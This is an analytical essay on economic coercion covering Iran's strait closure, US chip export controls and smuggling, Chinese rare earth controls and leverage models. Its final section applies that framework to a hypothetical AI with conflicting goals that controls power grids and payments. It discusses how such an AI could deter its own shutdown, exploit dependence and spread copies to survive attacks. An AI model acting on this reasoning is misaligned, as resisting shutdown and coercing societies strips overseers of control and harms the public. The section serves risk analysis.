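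The American blockade would count as a success if, without a new bombing campaign, Iran accepted strict nuclear limits or reopened the strait before getting relief. Iran would be more likely to make these concessions if its security forces went unpaid or its leaders split. Iran's closure would count as a success if the United States lifted sanctions or accepted permanent Iranian tolls to get the strait reopened. If the two sides only lift their cutoffs together, each will mainly have ended the other's cutoff. If the war resumes and one side then gives way, most of the credit should go to military force.

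## Judge a technology cutoff: AI chips and rare earths

The United States and China restrict what they sell each other through export licenses, which are easier to evade than a naval blockade but also easier to relax. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the advanced chips that run AI systems and to the machines that make those chips. China has restricted exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in the strong magnets in cars, wind turbines and missiles. China has used its controls to bargain, whereas the United States mainly wants to slow China's technological progress.

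### What counts as success for the chip controls

The stated aim of *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, is to keep China from getting technology to modernize its military. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary of the December 2024 rules by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes a broader aim of delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its chip industry. Neither aim includes a step China could take to end the controls, so in Pape's terms they are closer to economic warfare than to sanctions.

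The measure of success is therefore how much less computing power China has, and how much later its AI systems reach a given level, than if there were no controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that since 2022 about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. Nobody can observe what China's share would have been without the controls. They have halved it if it would have been 20 percent, but cut it by only a sixth if it would have been 12 percent.

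The rules have also changed too often to count as one steady policy:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad limits on selling China advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Tighter chip limits, which also cover Chinese-headquartered companies abroad |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly |
| January–May 2025 | A worldwide licensing system, which the next administration declined to enforce |
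| April–July 2025 | A license requirement for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, and then its removal |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for some chips, in place of a presumption of refusal |
| November 2026 | Limits on Chinese companies' remote use of chips, and licenses for five more countries |

When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. China apparently cared more about building its own industry than about getting the H20, so threatening to withhold it again would have given Washington little leverage. The January 2026 rule allowed each product's shipments to China to reach up to half of its American shipments, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reported that sales of the stronger H200 had stalled.

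The November rule closes a legal gap that let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licenses for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

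### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the processing power of a single H100, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power, with the rest coming from legal imports and domestic production.

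The estimate combines two methods. One adds up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the number of chips each handles in a year. The median is 530,000 with the first method and 700,000 with the second.

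The two estimates roughly agree, which is reassuring, but both depend on guesses about undetected smuggling. If 150,000 of the reported H100-equivalents really reached China and investigators had found a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be 600,000. It would be 1.5 million if they had found a tenth, and under 190,000 if they had found four fifths. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, used a similar method to estimate that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024 alone, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

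China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade records can also differ for innocent reasons.

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

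Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, writes that Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but that the company kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers. Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. McGuire, who supports the controls, complains that senators could not get Huang to say how many chips Megaspeed had received. The hearing confirmed that smuggling happens but did little to narrow the estimates of its scale.

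### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, and they are much more powerful. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory that is easier to make in China. Of the rest, 510,000 depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smugglers, and only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories. Some of Huawei's apparent success at replacing foreign parts therefore comes from smuggling and stockpiling, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent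 of Nvidia's through 2028.

The limits on chipmaking machines may stay effective for longer. Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI expects that gap to last through 2030. China's engineers know the principles but still lack the most advanced machines and experience running them.

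However, Nvidia supplies the whole world, while Huawei mostly has to supply China. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Huawei's output this year would add more than 40 percent to that stock. Huawei has also gained customers because of the controls. Before the controls, Nvidia had 90 percent of the Chinese market, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026.

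### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) compared models that anyone can download with the best closed models available to the public. On December 3, the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The gap may be wider in practice, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

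McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, supports the view that the controls hurt. It reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a new model by DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, and that DeepSeek still served most of its users with Western hardware. But *Kimi K3*, an assessment of an earlier Moonshot model in the newsletter Interconnects, credits Moonshot with competing at the frontier on far fewer resources by scaling up known methods well.

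Money could also explain part of the gap. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably buy fewer chips even if they could buy freely. Access to chips also doesn't guarantee a good model. Amazon faces no such controls, but its Ergo model, the best American downloadable model, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi.

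The 93 days measure today's gap, not the delay the controls caused, because without controls Chinese companies might still trail for other reasons, or might have taken the lead. The controls have very probably reduced China's computing power greatly. The evidence that they have held back its best models is weaker, perhaps because a follower can copy methods that the leader found only after many failed experiments. A shortage of chips should matter more for running those models for hundreds of millions of people than for developing them.

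### Rare earths in 2010

China produced about 97 percent of the world's rare earths in 2010. That September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with Japanese coast guard ships near islands both countries claim. Traders soon reported that rare earth shipments to Japan had stopped. Japan released the captain within days, so the cutoff looks like a quick success.

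But China denied imposing an embargo, and it was also pressing Japan in other ways, including by suspending high-level contacts and detaining four Japanese employees of a construction company. Shipments stayed disrupted until November, long after the captain had gone home. If China had been disrupting them to free him, it would have had no reason to continue after he was released, so the stoppage contributed little to his release.

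China had also cut its export quotas for all buyers, and the prices of some rare earths rose more than tenfold by mid-2011 before collapsing. In *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (2014), a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, the political scientist Eugene Gholz found that markets had adjusted quickly. Companies were already developing mines in Australia and the United States, exporters in China evaded the quotas, and buyers found ways to use less. Oil refiners, for example, switched to catalysts containing less rare earth.

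The adjustment ended the immediate shortage, but not all of it lasted. Low prices helped bankrupt Molycorp, the owner of the American mine, in 2015. China continued to dominate refining and magnet making, so buyers still depended on it.

### The 2025 controls and the truce

In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced high tariffs on most countries, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. In May, its magnet exports were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week, Suzuki halted production of its Swift car, and several European parts makers stopped production lines.

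According to the US Geological Survey, the United States imported only about $170 million of rare earth compounds and metals in 2024, not counting the magnets inside imported parts. The potential damage from a cutoff was far larger. If a missing magnet worth a few dollars leaves a car without a motor, the carmaker can't sell the car, and redesigning the motor takes months.

After talks in June, China issued more licenses and its magnet exports recovered by August. The United States lifted new limits on chip design software and let Nvidia sell the H20 again. SemiAnalysis reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the Nvidia sales were needed to restart China's shipments. He had reason to stress that link, since the sales were controversial at home and Nvidia had also lobbied for them.

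The dispute grew again in the autumn. On September 29 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. On October 9 China announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign goods that contain even small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. On October 30 he and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in South Korea:

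| The United States agreed to | China agreed to |
|---|---|
| Suspend the ownership rule for a year | Suspend the October controls for a year |
| Halve a 20 percent tariff linked to the drug fentanyl | Act against exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl |
| Suspend new port fees on Chinese ships | Suspend its own port fees and buy American soybeans |

Much of this exchange only undid what the two sides had done in the previous month. The tariff cut went further, but China got it partly by making other promises. The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 stayed in place. Even so, China got the United States to allow the H20, and later to drop a security rule within weeks of issuing it. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott would probably score this as a success. Pape might leave the case out as a trade dispute, though export controls on chips are security policy.

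The conditions favored China. V was small, because the United States gave up little by suspending a month-old rule. C was large, and the May stoppages had made it believable. Licensing also helped raise q, since China could show good faith by approving shipments one at a time.

### China's leverage in late 2026

On November 9, China extended its suspension of the October controls until January 10, 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. A separate suspension of limits on other critical minerals bound for the United States runs until January 27, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). Short extensions maintain the threat while the two governments negotiate, but they also give buyers a reason to look for other suppliers.

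China's April 2025 licensing rules have stayed in force. They cover dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures, and China still refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

New suppliers are emerging. The Australian company Lynas began separating dysprosium and terbium in Malaysia in 2025. MP Materials, which now owns the American mine, has opened a magnet factory in Texas and plans a much larger one for 2028. To protect MP Materials from Molycorp's fate, the US government guaranteed it a price of $110 a kilogram for its main magnet material for ten years, in a deal made in July 2025. If the market price fell to $60, the guarantee would cost the government $50 million for every 1,000 tons.

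The United States also announced a minerals stockpile of about $12 billion in February 2026. Rare earths are cheaper to store than oil, but stored oxide is of little use to a carmaker unless someone outside China can turn it into the right magnets. China's leverage has therefore probably declined only a little so far, and should decline faster if the larger factories open on time.

### Why the easier cutoff to escape won more

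| | American chip controls | Chinese rare earth controls |
|---|---|---|
| Share of supply | Nvidia had about 90 percent of China's market before the controls | More than 90 percent of world refining |
| Time to replace | Beyond 2030 for chips as good as Nvidia's | Months to use less, and several years to build refineries and magnet factories |
| Smuggling | Supplied about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025 | Common under the old quotas, but harder for magnets made to order |
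| Demand | None that would end the main controls | Relax particular tariffs and export rules |

High market shares in AI chips and rare earths give different kinds of leverage. China can buy older or smuggled chips and connect more of them together, so a shortage makes its AI more expensive without stopping it. A shortage of rare-earth magnets can stop a factory within weeks. China's threat was therefore strongest at the start, while the American controls depend on Nvidia and TSMC continuing to improve faster than their Chinese rivals.

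China also asked for things the United States could grant quickly. The United States could try to use its chip controls to coerce China by offering to lift them in return for a specific concession. To make that offer believable, it would have to give up part of its goal of slowing China, and Congress is moving to make the controls harder to lift. McGuire expects Congress to pass a law by the end of the year that would keep Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months, whatever China offers.

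## Test whether controlling a whole supply stops the leakage

Even buyers of Chinese rare earths have a few other suppliers. A sender that owned every mine and refinery would never lose a customer to a rival. Thieves and smugglers could still take its goods, though, and its targets could still make their own, fight for the supply or refuse its demands.

### Leverage as the cost of losing access

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn Hirschman's idea of dependence into a quantity that economists can estimate. In their model, a powerful sender makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to foreign firms. A firm that accepts does what the sender demands and can still buy everything. A firm that refuses loses every input the sender controls, then rearranges its purchases to earn as much as it can with the rest. The sender's power is the difference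 between the two outcomes, before counting the cost of the demand:

power = log(profit with all inputs) − log(profit after the cutoff).

The firm accepts any demand that costs less than this. Power in this sense equals leverage in the earlier test, q × C − R, when q is 1 and R is zero. The model therefore assumes that the target trusts the sender to keep its word and make no further demands.

The sender can also combine threats. In the companion paper, *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), the sender does best by threatening to end as many relationships as it can if the target disobeys in any one of them. The target will still refuse if complying would hurt it more than the cutoff.

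### Why the last few percent matter most

Suppose a firm buys a bundle of similar inputs from several foreign countries, and the sender controls a share w of its spending on that bundle. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution between the different countries' versions. After the cutoff, the same spending on the bundle buys only

(1 − w)^(1/(σ − 1))

of what it bought before. If w is 0.9 and σ is 6, the exponent is 1/5, and the fifth root of 0.1 is about 0.63. The firm's money goes 63 percent as far.

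| Share the sender controls | What the same spending buys if σ = 6 | If σ = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 87 percent | 41 percent |
| 85 percent | 68 percent | 9 percent |
| 90 percent | 63 percent | 5 percent |
| 95 percent | 55 percent | 2 percent |
| 99 percent | 40 percent | 0.3 percent |

Clayton and colleagues use an elasticity of substitution of 6 for goods and most services, and 1.78 for finance, where one country's payment system is a poor replacement for another's. The last few percent of supply matter so much because the target's loss depends on how much remains outside the sender's control. Raising the sender's share from 90 to 99 percent increases the supply it controls by a tenth but removes nine tenths of the target's alternatives.

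In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), an article for general readers, Clayton and colleagues argue that an alternative supplier with a 10 percent share can let a medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure.

The table greatly exaggerates the effect on a whole economy, because the target also has suppliers at home and spends only part of its money on the bundle. The full formula allows for both. In the average country in the data, finance takes 5 percent of firms' spending, and 17 percent of that goes abroad. For such a country, the formula implies that a financial cutoff lowers profits by about 26 log points if the sender controls 99 percent of foreign finance, 11 if it controls 90 percent and 8 if it controls 80 percent. (Log points are close to percentages when they are small.) A rival that grows from 1 to 10 percent of the market therefore removes more than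 half of the sender's financial power, and gaining another 10 percentage points removes about a third of what is left.

The formula can show why approaching total control is valuable, but it isn't reliable at exactly 100 percent. For finance, it then gives an infinite loss, even for a country with its own banks. Clayton and colleagues keep the share below 100 percent and note that a varying elasticity would be more realistic in such extreme cases.

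### American and Chinese power

The estimates below, based on 2019 data, show how much profit firms in each country would lose, in log points. The American coalition includes the euro area, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In the Chinese coalition, China is joined by Russia, Belarus, Syria and Iran.

| Target | United States alone | American coalition | China alone | Chinese coalition |
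|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 13.8 | 25.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Vietnam | 1.4 | 12.0 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| India | 1.3 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Russia | 0.8 | 7.9 | 1.8 | Member |
| China | 0.6 | 4.2 | – | – |
| United States | – | Member | 1.0 | 1.1 |

These are losses of profit, and profits make up roughly a fifth of national income in the model. A 10 percent fall in profits would therefore cost a country about 2 percent of its income.

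Allies multiply American power over Russia by ten, while China's allies add almost nothing to its power over Vietnam. The difference is greatest in finance. The United States alone supplies the average country with 22 percent of its imported financial services, and its coalition supplies 78 percent. China supplies 5 percent, with or without its partners. Clayton and colleagues conclude that American power relies on finance and Chinese power on manufacturing. The evidence for the claim about China is clear, but finance accounts for more than half of American power over only four of the 36 countries they list. A more accurate claim is that finance contributes far more to American power than its small share of spending would suggest.

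The coalition figures apply only if every member joins the cutoff and stays in it, which the Arab oil producers did not manage in 1973. One holdout can matter a great deal. In a conference discussion summarized by NBER, an American economics research organization, Maggiori suggested that winning over Singapore might raise the American side's control of world finance from 95 to 98 percent. If Singapore sided with China instead, the United States would lose much of its power, but China would gain little because it would still be far from controlling the market.

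### Defenses and self-restraint

A country that expects threats can reduce its dependence in advance. Clayton and colleagues show this with a payment system that becomes more useful as more countries join. Each country can also build its own system, which improves as its banks use it.

Suppose a country's banks would earn 100 with the global system. If they rely on it, their neglected home system would earn them only 70, so the sender can demand 30. If the country bans the global system and develops its own, they earn 80, so the country chooses the ban and the sender gets nothing. If the sender could credibly promise never to take more than 10, the banks would keep 90, the country would stay, and both sides would be better off.

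In the simplest version of the model, every country bans the sender's system, and all of them end up poorer than if nobody had been able to make threats. Each country that leaves also makes the system less useful to those that remain. Clayton and colleagues call this complete break an extreme result and expect only a tendency in that direction. They recommend diversifying the few inputs that one sender dominates, because a small change there adds a lot of security.

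They also suggest that the United States built institutions such as the World Trade Organization partly to make its restraint believable. The more completely a sender controls a supply, the less anyone else can do to hold it to a promise of restraint, so its targets have more reason to look for alternatives.

Russia's preparations seem to fit the model, but the data are poor. The 2024 version of *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* estimated that Russia's efforts after 2014 had roughly halved the American coalition's financial power over it by 2021. The 2026 version calls the evidence inconclusive and keeps the calculation as an illustration, in which the coalition's share of Russia's imported finance falls from about 93 to 84 percent. One of the datasets shows only a slight decline, and Russia's dealings with China are probably underreported.

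### How far to trust the numbers

The elasticities are very uncertain. Clayton and colleagues use two sets of published estimates, which put the elasticity for motor vehicles at 2.0 and 9.7. If a sender that controlled 90 percent of a country's foreign supply cut it off, the same spending would buy 10 percent as much as before under the first estimate and 77 percent under the second.

Broad categories also hide small but vital inputs. The model gives China only 1.0 log point of power over the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the effect of China's magnet controls in 2025, and Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that their categories can conceal Chinese control of rare earths. They aim to measure losses in the medium run, when firms have had time to change what they buy but their country has not had time to build a new industry or financial system. The loss will usually be larger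 in the first weeks and smaller after several years.

The model also assumes that the target is too small to affect world prices, so the remaining suppliers can sell it much more at the old price. This assumption matters most for claims about a whole supply. A country that uses 1 percent of the world's supply could easily meet its needs from independent producers with 10 percent. If the sender cut off everyone at once, those producers would have to serve the whole world, and their prices would soar. A small independent source therefore protects one small target far better than it protects the whole world.

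Coercing a large target can hurt the sender too. Mayer (2025, *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*), discussing a related paper that uses the same approach, simulated what would happen if the United States doubled the cost of trading with one country. When the target was Vietnam, it lost up to about 3 percent of its income, while the United States lost almost nothing. When the target was China, the United States lost up to about 2 percent of its income.

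Mayer also considers a sender that makes the same demand of many countries and threatens them all with the same punishment. As the demand grows, the countries that still comply give more, but others stop complying because they prefer the punishment. Beyond some point, asking for more gets the sender less in total. A sender that controlled a world supply would face this problem unless it could tailor its threats to each target, which takes a lot of information about each one.

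Frieden (2026), in *Comment*, argues that even a precise measure of economic loss would leave much of the question unanswered, because a government's political aims may be unknowable and outsiders can't easily tell what it would sacrifice for them. He also thinks such models need to include more of the domestic politics that connect hardship to a decision. In the earlier notation, the model estimates a version of C but cannot measure V.

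### Ways out that remain

A sender that controls the whole supply of a good can stop the target from buying it elsewhere, but the target can still hold out for a time by using stocks and rationing, as Japan did with oil and the United States did with rubber. The sender can prevent stockpiling only by limiting the target's purchases years in advance.

Mayer notes that a sender can stop selling a critical input but can't keep the target from developing its own production unless it also controls the target's land, raw materials and workshops. Pressure also encourages invention. Frieden cites polyurethane and methadone, which Nazi Germany developed to replace rubber and opium. *Geoeconomic Pressure* (Manela, 2025) summarizes a study of company reports and earnings calls, which found that firms affected by tariffs mainly change their prices, while those affected by export controls mainly invest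 in research. That research may come too late unless a working process already exists.

A target can also attack the supply, as Japan did when it answered the oil embargo by seizing oil fields. Mayer notes that this approach to economic threats barely covers the use of force, and Maggiori told the NBER conference that he and his coauthors had not explored the link to military conflict in detail. Complete control may make an attack more likely, because a target with no other seller has less to gain by waiting. If the sender produces everything in a few large plants, those plants are also as exposed to attack as Germany's wartime fuel factories were.

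The people who guard the supply may profit from letting some of it leak. If a ration costs $1 and a hungry family will pay $20, a guard who diverts 100 rations a month can make $1,900.

Finally, the target can refuse and bear the loss. Whether it does depends partly on whether the sender threatens a firm or a government. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single firm considers only what it would lose by giving in. It ignores that dropping a rival's technology makes that technology less useful to other firms. The sender can therefore win over firms one by one on terms that their government would reject. A government considers the wider damage, but if it gives in, it can impose the sender's demand on firms that the sender could not reach. People who depend on one supplier are therefore in a stronger position if they can act together.

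### The layers a sender has to hold

To close as many of these routes as possible, a sender needs control of at least five things at the same time:

| Layer | What the sender must control | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Every source, including small ones and the materials for substitutes | Other producers fill the gap |
| Transport | Ports, roads, pipelines and warehouses | Buyers elsewhere resell to the target |
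| Payment | Money, credit and barter | The target can pay smugglers |
| Monitoring | Knowledge of who holds and uses the supply | The target builds up hidden stocks |
| Force | Loyal guards at every important site | The target seizes or destroys the supply |

The senders in the earlier cases controlled only parts of the supply. The Arab governments of 1973 did not control transport, and the United States controls neither Iran's oil fields nor its land borders. The forces that besieged El Fasher came closer to full control, but only around a single city.

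Small failures in each layer add up. If producers, shippers, bankers, inspectors and guards each let 2 percent of the target's usual supply slip past them, about 90 percent stays under control (0.98 to the fifth power). If these leaks can grow when the target offers more money, they work like a small rival seller. At the elasticity for finance, the target's spending then buys about 5 percent of what it used to, compared with 0.7 percent if only one layer leaked. That is still desperate for the target, but about seven times better. Because power rises steeply near total control, a sender who gets there can lose much of that power through leaks that would hardly matter to a weaker sender.

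## Apply the steps to an AI that controls resources

An AI that ran a country's infrastructure could control more of those layers than any government has. The claim at issue is that AI systems with goals people do not share could gain power over whole societies without conquest, by controlling electricity, logistics, finance or computing.

### Who makes the claim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and that intelligent agents with very different final goals will still pursue similar intermediate ones. Acquiring resources is the usual example. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a system that manages a supply chain and therefore has reason to seek backup suppliers and its own computers, and to resist being shut down at critical times. A government that fears an embargo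 takes much the same precautions.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's second idea by working out what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. Such an agent tends to preserve its desires and keep its options open, but Gallow found no general tendency to acquire resources. The argument is therefore stronger for an AI with known, ambitious goals than for one we know nothing about.

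An AI that acquires resources may not gain power over people. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists money, computing power, automated infrastructure and human labor among the things that could help it do so. Coercion is only one way an AI might get people to work for it, since it could also pay or persuade them. Carlsmith writes that an AI could gain power largely by selling useful goods and services, but that gaining power on a large scale is hard even for an AI that seeks it. He still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 above 10 percent.

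*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, argues that an AI won't need to seize control because people will hand it over willingly. Suppose two investment firms use equally good AI systems. One checks every recommendation, while the other follows them blindly, makes many more trades and earns more. If the same happens in other industries, the first dangerous system will probably already run much of the economy.

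In 2025, Jan Kulveit and his co-authors described a different mechanism, called gradual disempowerment, in which no AI has to threaten anyone. According to the summary in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), institutions slowly stop serving human interests as AI systems outperform people in more and more fields. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the idea, points out that people have influence partly because they can refuse to work, and will lose that influence when the work no longer depends on them.

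In sanctions terms, workers are the sender and AI is the substitute. Suppose a strike would do a government 10 units of harm and conceding would do it 6. If the government trusts the strikers to return to work, it concedes. If AI can do most of the work and reduces the harm from the strike to 2, the government refuses. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticizes two scenarios of this kind and points out that both assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The history of embargoes gives some reason to doubt that assumption, since people who see their position weakening often act before they lose it.

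### When providers have cut customers off

There is no documented case of an AI withholding a vital supply from a society to get its way. But companies have withdrawn software and AI models from customers, usually because of sanctions or export rules. These cases show how quickly the harm arrives and what people do about it, but not whether customers would obey a demand, because the providers rarely made one.

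On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials were apparently worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, which the company considered a minor problem. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

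The government lifted the order 18 days later (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, 2026). These were limited demands on a company that the government could regulate anyway. In a larger dispute earlier that year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a supply chain blacklist (Dey, Dastin and Thomas, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026). The commitments reported in June did not include dropping that refusal.

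Customers had substitutes because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models kept running. Stan (2026) reports in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that, within three days, about 100 cybersecurity leaders had objected that the ban disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu filled the gap with its own model.

A similar thing happened in July 2025, when the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft suspended the company's email and office software within days. Nayara sued and turned to the Indian provider Rediff, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Microsoft restored the services shortly before a court hearing. Nayara cut back its refining, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy*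 (2025) attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

Nayara lost one digital provider and replaced it, but the Dutch bank Amsterdam Trade Bank lost several essential services at once. In April 2022, after the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on its Russian parent, other banks blocked the Dutch bank's accounts and many of its digital providers said they could not continue serving it. The bank was solvent but went bankrupt, according to the law professor Theodore Christakis in *When Governments Pull the Plug* (2025). An AI that controlled many systems could cut off several essential services to its targets at once, on a much larger scale.

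### Running the claim through the steps

Suppose an AI runs most of a country's power grid and payment system, and people discover that its goals conflict with theirs. The analysis below is an inference from the record of states, and no one has tested it on an AI.

**Demand.** If the AI demanded that the government hand over political control, the closest estimates are the 5 to 15 percent success rate for major demands and the 0 to 10 percent rate for bringing down a government. An AI that only wanted to stay switched on would be more likely to succeed, because it would only have to deter people from switching it off. It might not need to threaten them, because they would know that switching it off would cause a blackout.

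Officials would then have to compare the damage from shutting the AI down with the expected loss from leaving it on. If an immediate shutdown would do damage of 50, and they see a 10 percent chance that the AI will cause a loss of 400 if left on, the expected loss is 40, so they would leave it on. If manual backups reduced the damage from a shutdown to 30, they would switch it off.

**Damage.** A modern society stores almost no electricity, so cutting off the supply would do harm at once. MIRI says the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States lasted 29 hours, affected some 50 million people and may have killed as many as 90. A cloud failure can also affect customers who have no contract with the provider. Railway, which hosts other firms' software, suffered a major outage in 2026 and blamed Google Cloud for wrongly suspending its account (Hale, *Google Cloud accused of suspending major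 customer without any warning*, 2026).

**Substitution.** The damage would depend on whether engineers could still run the grid by hand and whether other AI systems could take over. Germany had months to replace Russian gas, but a grid operator might have hours, so substitutes would have to be in place beforehand. Engineers who had stopped practicing manual control might have lost the skill.

**Leakage.** A digital supplier can watch its customers more closely than a navy can watch tankers. Leiphone's *AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」*, a Chinese report from September 2026, describes how a Singapore account for Anthropic's Claude models was blocked after a Chinese holiday work schedule revealed its link to China. But some customers keep their access for a long time. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) reports that when Russian users began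 complaining of blocked accounts in October, one said he had paid $200 a month for more than a year. Electricity would leak less than software access, because people can't easily smuggle enough of it to run a city.

**Preparation.** Earlier scares have led some governments and companies to prepare. Christakis reports that the three American companies that control more than 72 percent of Europe's cloud market responded to European fears in 2025 by offering services designed to keep running through a political dispute. The Fable shutdown brought new calls in Britain for independence (Computer Weekly, *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*, 2026). But these plans mostly protect against a foreign government. A European data center that runs the same AI as an American one would not protect against that AI.

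**Decision-makers.** Governments usually shift hardship onto the public, as Iraq's did. An AI that controlled payments and the power supply might direct more of it at officials, which would raise s, their share of the harm. But those officials would have little reason to expect relief, because they could not easily check the AI's intentions and any concession might make it stronger. So q would be low and R high.

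**Sender cost.** The AI's data centers need electricity, cooling and spare parts. If it blacked out a region, it could lose the technicians, factories and transport that keep its hardware working. This risk would shrink as robots took over the work.

### How an AI could differ from a state

Several features of an AI could make its threats stronger than a government's, but each also has a limit.

| Feature | How it could help the AI | What limits it |
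|---|---|---|
| Control of many systems at once | Leaves people fewer ways around a cutoff | Gives everyone the same opponent |
| Close monitoring | Reduces leakage | Gives people a reason to stop using systems that watch them |
| Patience | Removes the elections and public fatigue that wear down governments | Its hardware needs constant upkeep |
| Little need for trade | Lowers the cost of a long cutoff | Gives people less reason to believe it would restore supplies |

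The most serious limit is physical force. Power stations and data centers have fixed locations, and people could attack them, as Iranian drones did in the Gulf this year. Carlsmith notes that an AI might avoid some of this danger by keeping copies in many places, but that most of the world's infrastructure is built for people to use.

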